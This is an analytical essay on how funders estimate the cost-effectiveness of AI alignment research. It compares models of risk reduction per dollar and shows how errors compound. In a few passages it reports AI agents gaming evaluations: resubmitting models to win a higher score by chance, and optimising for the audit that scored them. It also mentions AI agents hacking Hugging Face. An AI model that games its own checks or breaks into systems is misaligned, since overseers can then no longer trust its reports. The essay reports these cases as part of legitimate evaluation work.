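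A forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study that would count the hits. Such a count would be useful, but it would first require defining a hit and estimating what would have happened without the grant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is a recent example of the difficulty. Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still funds it. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood was one of two key organisations OpenAI turned to after AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A reviewer could fairly say that the grants helped create expertise that a large company later needed. To call them a hit, the reviewer would also have to know whether Redwood's work prevented any harm and whether another group would have done it.

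## Calculations of risk reduction per dollar for AI alignment research

To score a grant like Redwood's, a funder would need to know how much it lowered the chance of a disaster. Nobody can measure that, so people who compare alignment research with other causes calculate it from assumptions. Nearly all of them use some version of this formula:

benefit per dollar = probability of catastrophe × share removed by the work × value at stake / cost

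A comment on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) gives an example in which AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and another $1 billion of safety research would remove 1% of that risk. The research would then lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each.

### Converting the units

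Reducing the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 800,000 expected lives among people alive today. At $1 billion per basis point, each expected life saved costs $1,250.

| Cost per basis point | Cost per expected present life |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $12.50 |
| $100 million | $125 |
| $1 billion | $1,250 |
| $4 billion | $5,000 |
| $20 billion | $25,000 |

The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a funder who cares only about people alive now should prefer them once alignment research costs more than about $4 billion per basis point of risk reduction. Lewis estimates that the average person would lose 32.5 years of life if everyone died tomorrow, which would put the limit at about $2.6 billion under Coefficient Giving's current threshold of $100 per healthy year.

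The conversion assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. Many definitions of existential risk also include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, and preventing those saves fewer present lives. The conversion also gives no value to future generations.

Some inputs to the formula are more uncertain than others. Population figures are reliable, and a funder usually knows what a project costs. There are at least surveys on the probability of catastrophe, including one of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the share of the risk that a project removes is almost always a guess.

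### The size of a doubling

Many people state that guess as the share of the risk removed by each doubling of the field, the tractability parameter. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, applies the approach to a single career. If returns are logarithmic, S is total spending so far, p is the probability of catastrophe and t is the tractability parameter, then

cost of the next basis point = 0.0001 × S × ln(2) / (p × t)

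If the risk is 10%, each doubling of total spending removes 10% of that risk, and the field has spent $1 billion so far, then reducing the risk by another basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs about $6.9 million. That rises to about $69 million if the field has already spent $10 billion.

Estimates of the field's size vary by more than that. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, cites a 2022 estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that 100 to 800 people worked full-time on AI safety. He uses a range of 300 to 10,000 people to allow for growth since then and for useful research that goes by other names. He assumes that each person costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year and has worked in the field for three to seven years.

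Multiplying the low ends together, then the high ends, gives yearly spending of $21 million to $1.5 billion and total spending of $63 million to $10.5 billion. In the formula above, that range alone puts the cost of the next basis point anywhere from about $0.4 million to $73 million. The uncertainty is probably smaller than this, since the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. However, NunoSempere posted the work in July 2026, several years after writing it, so even this wide range may be out of date.

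### Jones's model of national spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a whole country should spend. This is Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study of falling research productivity, not the Jones of Jones and Summers. His model has a typical American who faces a single risk of extinction, ten years away in the baseline, and can give up some consumption to reduce it. If x is spending, the risk is

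δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. The first dollars reduce the risk most, and the risk never falls below (1 − φ) × δ₀.

Spending is at its best level when the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the value of a little more consumption today. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from a little more spending, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts it to the present. Jones rearranges this as

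s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the elasticity of risk with respect to spending, and v is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With an elasticity of 0.01, a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 1.8%.

The full calculation uses these inputs.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
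| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% | Chosen to be conservative |
| Share that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | Assumed |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% | Assumed |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | US government agencies |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | Judged from recent AI progress |
| Value of future generations | 0 | 0 | Left out deliberately |

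In the baseline case, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges above. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Giving modest weight to future generations raised the average to 18.4%.

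These results fail a simple check. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about $88,000 per person, based on Jones's figure of $56,000 for yearly consumption. This spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million because people will be ten years older by then, and discounting brings it to about $6.8 million. The extra safety is therefore worth only about $23,000 per person.

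The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The equations treat ten years of income as one unit but measure the value of life in single years of income, so they overstate the value of life by a factor of ten. With consistent units, the first dollar spent at the baseline returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. By a rough calculation, it would also be zero in more than four-fifths of the simulations. The 15.8% figure would be correct for a risk of 10%, which is one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers. Spending anything would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4%.

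The assumed effectiveness of spending matters just as much. In the baseline, spending one year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, reduces risk by 25 basis points, an average of $1.2 trillion per basis point. Jones gives no evidence for this input, and it covers everything a country might do about AI risk, including regulation and security, so it can't be used as an estimate of the return to alignment research.

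Stanford GSB (2026) reports that Jones cannot give an exact figure but puts the best amount to spend at 1% of GDP or more, over $310 billion a year. Jones also writes in the abstract of the chapter published in 2025 that spending at least 1% can be justified in most scenarios. But with consistent units, the model does not support 1% as a minimum. If prevention is as expensive as the baseline assumes, a 1% risk justifies no spending. If prevention costs $1 billion per basis point, removing all 50 basis points of removable risk costs $50 billion in total, less than 0.2% of one year's GDP.

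*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compares Jones's result with current spending. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so if the target is the post's lower figure of $290 billion a year, the title implies that the field spends less than $290 million a year. That is plausible, but the estimated shortfall depends on Jones's percentages and is no more reliable than they are.

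### The case for governments

Jones cites a related work, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large public spending to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if it gives no weight to future generations. No global catastrophe on this scale has happened, so they can't calculate the risks from past frequencies and rely mainly on published estimates.

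A government can use this approach to judge whether a particular programme is worth its price without working out the ideal total budget. Reducing the risk by one basis point would save about 34,000 expected lives among the 340 million people in the United States. At $10 million per life, that is worth $340 billion. A programme expected to cost $1 billion per basis point would still be worth funding if it turned out to be 300 times less effective than officials thought.

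This is a stronger argument than Jones's percentages because it leaves so much room for error. But somebody still has to show that a particular programme reduces the risk at all, because a large margin doesn't help if the true effect is zero. Shulman and Thornley's case is also for preventing catastrophes in general, and some of that work, such as preparing for pandemics, has more direct evidence behind it than alignment research does.

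### Research years per dollar

A cost-effectiveness estimate can measure the amount of research produced, which avoids guessing the effect on risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) does this for three events aimed at machine-learning researchers. One was a prize for detecting trojans, which are hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave. The other two were a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference.

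The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop specially designed inputs from fooling a model. For each participant,

QARYs = role × ability × sum over years of (research time × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI)

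An event's benefit is this total with the event minus the total without it. In the Center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists and gives each a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

The full model weights research by who does it and by topic. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. Research on trojans is assumed to be ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and research on stopping AI systems from seeking power 100 times as relevant. The model also discounts research by 20% a year, on the grounds that early work in a fast-growing field has more influence. At that rate, 60 years of steady work count as about five, so the simple example would score about 50 per $1 million.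 The Center acknowledges the opposite view, that the most useful safety research must wait for more advanced models.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

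The social event ranks first mainly because it cost about $15 per participant. A reader who examined the code calculated that the model assigned about half a QARY to each participant, and asked where the number came from. That is a lot to expect from one evening, even if a few participants changed what they worked on. The event also can't use much more money, so its high score is little help in deciding where to put the next million dollars.

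The inputs came from surveys of practitioners and the judgement of staff at the Center for AI Safety. The Center says most inputs were set after "a short moment of thought" and later adjusted for consistency. It also warns that the final impact could differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between two plausible views about which topics are relevant.

To convert these scores into risk reduction, a funder must decide how many QARYs remove one basis point of risk. If the number is 170,000, funding the scientist costs $1 billion per basis point and funding the social event costs about $6 million. If it is 1.7 million, both cost ten times as much. The model provides no basis for choosing between these numbers. It is more useful for comparing two events on the same research topic, because the conversion affects both equally and the disputed relevance weights matter much less.

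### Projects that do nothing or cause harm

Safety work can also fail completely or make things worse, for example by drawing attention to AI's power and encouraging others to build it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities included these possibilities in its 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. In each of 150,000 simulations, the model randomly selects whether a project helps, does nothing or causes harm. It then reports the years of healthy life gained per $1,000.

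The default settings for a very large AI project gave it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it had an effect, there was a 70% chance that it helped and a 30% chance that it did harm, with the harm 30% as large as the benefit. The project therefore had a 1.89% chance of helping and a 0.81% chance of doing harm. Including the harm lowers the expected benefit by about 13%. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the expected benefit would fall by 43%, and if the harm were more than about 2.3 times as large, the project would increase the risk on average.

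The model's implied cost per basis point of risk reduction is hard to determine. NunoSempere says the defaults involve a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and he converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. That conversion looks wrong. If the reduction is 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points, the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. If the project achieves that reduction only when it succeeds, the odds of failure and harm raise the cost to roughly $8 billion to $20 billion per basis point.

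These figures deserve little weight, because the model's builders do not endorse the default values. Shiller, who wrote the overview of the model, told readers in a reply to put "very little trust" in the defaults, since the team had trouble agreeing on values. One reader had noticed that the AI projects scored about as well as a project on natural disasters, although natural disasters are much less likely to cause extinction. Another pointed out that the large AI project was more likely to fail than the small one, and a member of the team agreed that this needed changing.

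The model is more informative about how such calculations behave. By default, it stops counting benefits after 1,000 years. When users extend that limit much further, the average result swings between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 simulations to the next, and settles only after billions of simulations. Rethink Priorities found that the result then depends mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. A better estimate of what alignment researchers can achieve would do little to reduce the uncertainty about either.

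### Dollars per basis point

Lewis asked whether reducing extinction risk is worthwhile for someone who cares only about people alive today. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly at about 0.01% a year. He also assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of one year's risk, a figure taken from a study of biological risks. His model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life.

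That average is higher than his other results imply. Lewis reports that the $1 billion would gain an expected 330,000 years of life, or about $3,000 per year of life. His average is higher because he averaged the cost per year of life over many simulations, and that cost is enormous in the runs where the money achieved little. A funder who wants the most benefit from a fixed budget should divide the budget by the average benefit, which gives the lower figure.

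On that basis, Lewis's estimate is about $77 billion per basis point, while the comment on his post implies $100 million. Both assume that $1 billion removes 1% of a risk. Nearly all of the gap arises because Lewis applies the 1% to a single year's risk of about 0.01%, while the commenter applies it to a 50-year risk of 10%.

Another comment describes a model built at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. Under its assumptions, 10,000 researchers working for ten years at £50,000 a year would lower the risk by one percentage point, at a cost of £50 million per basis point. The commenter thought in retrospect that the cost should be at least 10 to 100 times higher, and said the estimate of the research's effect was "just pulled from the air".

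NunoSempere starts from the whole field instead of a single project, because he finds its total effect easier to imagine. He guesses that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. Dividing the community's total cost by that reduction gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. The mean is much higher, at $94 billion, because the risk reduction is close to zero in a few of his simulations. Averaging the risk reduction per dollar instead gives the equivalent of about $7 million per basis point.

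The model makes research look too cheap in two ways. It counts only the benefits, although NunoSempere says the community's overall effect may have been negative. It also estimates the average return on past spending, which is probably higher than the return on the next dollar. But SoGive, the charity adviser that commissioned the work, suspected that the true risk reduction was larger and the community smaller, which would make research cheaper than the model estimates.

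| Estimate | Source of the effect on risk | Cost per basis point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, all AI risk measures | Assumed | $1.2 trillion | $1.5 million |
| Lewis's model, all extinction risks | Borrowed from a study of biological risks | $77 billion | $96,000 |
| Rethink Priorities' defaults, large AI project | Placeholder values | $133 million to $20 billion | $170 to $25,000 |
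| Comment on Lewis, AI safety research | Guess | $100 million | $125 |
| NunoSempere's median, AI safety community | Guess about the field's total effect | $27 million | $33 |

Other figures are what someone would pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point, not estimates of what that costs. Open Philanthropy values saving the world at $200 trillion, which is $20 billion per basis point. NunoSempere interprets this value as a standard for comparing such work with global health, and argues that people choosing between ways to reduce existential risk shouldn't pay that much if a cheaper one is available. He compares this to buying headphones. He would pay $6,000 for a good pair if he had to, but excellent ones cost less than $500.

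He suggests two limits for choosing between projects. Funders concerned with existential risk had perhaps $3 billion to $15 billion, and he put the total risk at 7% to 30%. If spending all of that money removed all of the risk, each basis point would cost about $5.4 million, so he would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. He would reject anything above about $3 billion per basis point, based on the cost of employing 10 million to 100 million people for decades to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. His median estimate for technical safety research falls between the two limits.

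## Whether the alignment figures carry information

To find out how much these estimates can tell a funder, it helps to rebuild one from its inputs.

### Rebuilding a career calculator

In April 2026, Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, published a calculator that values one new graduate's career in AI safety at $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. He tried to keep every assumption modest so that the result would be a lower limit.

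| Input | Default | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Share of the risk removed by each doubling of research | 5% | A comment on a similar 2022 post |
| Research by the whole field | 15,000 researcher-years | The calculator's own total |
| Research by the graduate in 3.6 years | 1.7 researcher-years | Data on Norwegian academics |
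| Share that nobody else would have done | 30% | Judgement |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion | Birth rates and a guess about other extinction risks |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell |

Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is 0.016% of a doubling, so

lives saved = 0.75% × 5% × 0.016% × 30% × 90 billion ≈ 1,650

At $4,000 each, these lives are worth $6.6 million in donations, about half the published $13.6 million. Hazem also argues that a donation to GiveWell's charities is worth only 74% of its face value, because advanced AI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the people the donation saved. This adjustment raises the cost of a life to $5,400 and the total to $8.9 million, but the published figure doesn't include it. In the comments he mentions a tractability of 7%, which would give $9.3 million before the adjustment. A tractability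 of 10% would give about $13 million, so the calculator may have used a different value from the article's.

In May 2026, a member of Samotsvety pointed out a larger error. The group's estimate of the risk was 25%, not 0.75%. Correcting this raises the result by a factor of 33, from $13.6 million to about $450 million. Hazem could not say where 0.75% had come from. He left the article unchanged, warned that other numbers in it were probably wrong too, and now endorses the article only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

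Nobody could have spotted the mistake from the answer alone. $13.6 million and $450 million are equally believable figures for a safety career, because there is no measured career to compare them with. By contrast, an economist who calculated that hybrid corn had multiplied yields by 33 would know at once that something was wrong.

The same forecaster thought most of the other inputs looked about right, and had separately reached a result close to the corrected one. The agreement is only weakly reassuring if both calculations rely on a guess about the share of risk each doubling removes. Hazem writes that nobody has measured that share, and that he can find no empirical basis for it.

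### How errors combine

Suppose an estimate multiplies five inputs, and each is uncertain tenfold, meaning that the top of its plausible range is ten times the bottom. If all five could be at the same extreme together, the product would be uncertain 100,000-fold. But independent errors partly cancel. On a base-10 logarithmic scale each range has a width of 1, and for bell-shaped errors the widths combine as

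width of product = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.24

Since 10^2.24 is about 170, the product is uncertain about 170-fold.

| Uncertainty of the five inputs | Uncertainty of the product |
|---|---|
| All tenfold | 170-fold |
| Four tenfold, one exact | 100-fold |
| Four tenfold, one 1,000-fold | 4,000-fold |
| Four exact, one 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

The last two rows are closer to alignment research. Tractability is so uncertain that even if we knew everything else exactly, the estimate would still span a 1,000-fold range. More work on GiveWell's cost per life or the output of Norwegian academics would barely improve Hazem's estimate.

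The inputs may not be independent. If alignment is very hard, the risk is high but each doubling of research removes little of it, so errors in these two inputs offset each other and the range is narrower. If an optimist about safety research chose every input, the errors add up and the range is wider.

A wider range also raises the mean relative to the median. If the 170-fold range covers 90% of the possibilities, the mean is 3.4 times the median. With a 4,000-fold range, it is about 24 times the median. A funder who maximises expected value uses the mean, which then depends mostly on the unlikely cases where research works extremely well. Those cases have the least evidence.

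An estimate with a 170-fold range can still be informative. Under the shrinkage formula, with a prior spread of 0.5, a claim that a project is 100 times better than usual would still justify treating it as five times better. But the published costs per basis point differ by a factor of more than 40,000, though they cover different kinds of work. By comparison, the corrections to the farm estimates lowered the median benefit-cost ratio by a factor of less than ten.

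### Research that increases the risk

The errors described so far concern the size of the effect, but safety research could also increase the risk, a possibility Rethink Priorities included in its model. In the discussion of Hazem's post, Michael Dickens wrote that much past safety research had probably done harm, because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, called getting the sign of the effect right "the hard part" and thought that even useless work does harm by taking attention from better work.

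*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that work on obvious safety problems could have low or even negative value. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow deployment of an AI system while it has an obvious safety problem. If researchers solve the obvious problems, deployment comes sooner, which leaves less time to work on the problems that leaders don't notice or understand.

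Losing time before deployment can add more risk than people expect. Suppose everyone else's work lowers the risk by half a percentage point for each year before companies deploy a dangerous system. Each week of that work then lowers the risk by about one basis point (0.01 percentage points). A project that lowers the risk by one basis point itself but brings deployment forward by two weeks therefore raises the risk overall.

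Competition between companies could produce the same result. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" means the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that, without regulation, only cautious companies will adopt costly new safeguards, so they will fall behind and a reckless company will lead the field. The post describes the claim that caution slows companies down as perhaps its weakest step. That claim is doubtful for safeguards that also make a product more reliable, since a reckless company would want those too. The argument is stronger for expensive tests that customers never see, but it no longer applies under regulation that binds every company.

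The main reply to the argument about speed is that companies had strong commercial reasons to make AI systems follow instructions, and would have developed the same techniques anyway. That reduces the harm attributable to the research, but also the benefit, because the safety gains would have come anyway. A better reply is that obvious problems may not delay deployment. If competition pushes companies to release systems with known faults, fixing a fault makes the system safer without changing the release date. Whether a fix brings release forward probably depends on the fault and the company, and nobody can observe when a system would have been released without the research.

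Hazem suggested adding the possibility of harm to the calculator by giving research a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%. The table extends his example.

| Chance that research helps | Expected change in risk per doubling |
|---|---|
| 90% | −8% |
| 70% | −4% |
| 55% | −1% |
| 50% | 0 |
| 45% | +1% |

If someone is 90% sure that research helps, allowing for harm lowers its estimated value by only a fifth, but if they are closer to 50% sure, a small change in that probability can cut the estimate to a tenth or make it negative.

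An average over the whole field can also hide large differences. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* says that its numbers have "gigantic error bars" and that some people's work is probably harmful on balance, but that everyone disagrees about whose. Dickens would avoid work that directly helps companies sell AI, and thinks newcomers should be able to explain how past research did harm before they start. This advice is sensible, and adjusting the calculator would not replace it.

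### What carries over from measured fields

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that alignment research averted, whereas Griliches could compare hybrid corn with ordinary corn in a field trial, and medical researchers can count surviving patients. Suppose we think alignment research is equally likely to have cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 1% or to have left it at 10%. If no catastrophe follows, the probability that the research worked rises only from 50% to 52%.

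We can therefore learn almost nothing about alignment research from the percentage returns in older fields. The methods are more useful, because an evaluator of alignment research should still count the failures, ask what other people would have done otherwise, and separate the return on the next dollar from the average return. It is also reasonable to guess that alignment research has diminishing returns and a few very large successes, since both are common in many kinds of research.

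The usual delays between research and its effects fit the calculator's timeline badly. The calculator assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, arrives around 2033, so a student who graduates in 2029 has only 3.6 working years. Hazem attributed that date to a January 2026 forecast that doesn't exist. If alignment research took effect as slowly as American farm research, less than 0.01% of its total effect would arrive within four years. If it took effect immediately and depreciated by 15% a year, as economists often assume for industrial research, about half would arrive in that time.

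Some alignment research probably reaches use much sooner than farm research, because a company can train a model with a new method within weeks, while farm research has to wait for farmers to adopt its results. Theoretical work could easily take decades. Assuming a single delay for the whole field would overstate the return on theoretical work and understate the return on the faster research.

AI systems are also changing what research costs. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, an AI agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At $4 an hour, 15,000 researcher-years of 2,000 hours each would cost $120 million. If an agent's hour were as useful as a person's, spending that sum would double the field's total research and, by Hazem's default, remove 5% of the risk. Few people would believe that result, because agents are far better at some kinds of research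 than others. Anyone who counts researcher-years now has to specify whether people or AI agents do the research.

### A result that could be costed

The same experiment shows what a measurable return might look like. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems in small AI models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each problem, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor and shared their scores. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

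The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. The best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is partly luck.

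Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960. The human proposals cost up to $36,000, or about $5,100 per problem. Neither figure includes the cost of computing time for training or of building the tests. On sycophancy, the full system closed 23 to 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the comparison. The agents therefore cost roughly $33 to $41 per percentage point of the gap closed.

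A full accounting would subtract side effects. The models' instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them, and the check for lost ability could miss a drop of that size. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, mostly because agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

In a second test, an agent spent about 60 hours improving an early version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's safety score to 65%, while the released version scored 72%. The agent was optimising for the audit that produced these scores, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

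A cost per percentage point carries information that a company could use to choose between two ways of reducing sycophancy. To convert it into a cost per basis point of risk, somebody would have to know how much a better sycophancy score lowers the chance of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues call their tests "only proxies" for misbehaviour in deployed systems, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. Researchers could check whether models with better scores cause fewer incidents in use, but estimating how much that lowers the chance of catastrophe would still take judgement.

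The conversion might even be negative. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success. Even without trying to sabotage the work, automated researchers could make systematic errors there that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next system was safe. This is less of a danger for problems that already have good tests, which is why Chen and colleagues chose them.

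### Working backwards from a decision

The main defence of numerical estimates is that funders can't avoid them. Someone who gives $10 million to alignment research instead of malaria prevention is acting as if the research does at least as much good. We can calculate how effective the research would have to be to match malaria prevention, without guessing how effective it is.

At $5,000 per life, $10 million spent on malaria saves 2,000 people. With 8 billion people alive, $10 million of alignment research must lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 4 million to save as many in expectation. If AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction, that is 1/120,000 of the risk. If the field has already spent $1 billion, another $10 million is 1.4% of a doubling, so with logarithmic returns each doubling of total spending must remove at least 0.06% of the risk.

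The next table repeats the calculation with other inputs. The first two risk estimates come from a 2023 forecasting tournament that Hazem cites, and the third comes from Samotsvety.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Break-even tractability if $1 billion already spent | If $10 billion already spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (forecasters with strong records) | 0.46% | 4.6% |
| 3% (specialists) | 0.06% | 0.6% |
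| 25% (Samotsvety) | 0.007% | 0.07% |

In five of the six cases, the funder no longer has to decide whether each doubling removes 1% of the risk or 10%, because either figure supports the grant. In the sixth, where the risk is low and the field has already spent a lot, whether to make the grant depends on which figure the funder accepts.

Possible harm changes this conclusion. Suppose each doubling removes 5% of the risk if research helps and adds 5% if it does harm. With a 3% risk and $1 billion already spent, the grant is worthwhile if the chance that it helps is above 50.6%. In the sixth case, the chance has to be above 96%. For most of the table, then, whether the project helps or harms matters much more to the funder's decision than how much it helps. In value-of-information terms, evidence about whether a project would speed up deployment could change the decision, while a better estimate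 of tractability often could not.

The break-even point also depends on what else the money could fund. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post noted that Jones values an American life at about 2,000 times what the best charities spend to save a life. A project could easily be worth funding by the government's standard but not by a donor's. The reply was that Jones was writing for policymakers, who use the higher value for other decisions. That is a fair defence if the money would otherwise go to another American safety programme.

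Including future generations can make the test too easy to pass. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures research in one-in-a-million reductions in the risk. A commenter on it assumed that 10^36 people could eventually live in the Milky Way, in which case each second of a typical researcher's career would save about 10^22 expected lives. Almost any project with a positive effect on extinction risk would then pass the test, so passing it doesn't help to choose between them.

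Estimates are more useful when the two options being compared share the uncertain inputs. Several readers wanted Hazem to compare a safety career with donating to safety research rather than to GiveWell's charities. NunoSempere assumes a researcher costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year. At that rate, a donor could pay for the graduate's 1.7 researcher-years with about $120,000 to $255,000, or $33,000 to $71,000 for each year of the career. This assumes that qualified people are available and that their work is as likely as the graduate's to have happened anyway.

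Hazem's own comparison put the equivalent donation at $5.1 million a year. A student who already thinks safety research is the best cause should use the lower figure. The probability of catastrophe, the tractability parameter and the number of future people affect both options equally, so the figure doesn't depend on them. The student can also use evidence, such as salaries and the number of applicants per job, to argue about its remaining assumptions.

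Comparisons between different kinds of safety research are less reliable, because some kinds may do harm while others don't. A model that gives theoretical and commercially useful research the same tractability leaves out the main disagreement about how the two compare.

The estimates also can't be used to set a total budget, because that requires knowing how much risk each extra dollar removes at every level of spending. In slides from July 2025, Jones shows that optimal spending in his model is zero if any one of three inputs is five times smaller. He ends by asking what evidence there is that spending works.

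*Rethinking the value of working on AI safety* concludes from this ignorance that people should spread their efforts across several causes. That is reasonable advice for a large funder, because its first grants in each field are likely to achieve more than its later ones. It is weaker advice for one person choosing a career, because one person's work is too small to use up a field's best opportunities.
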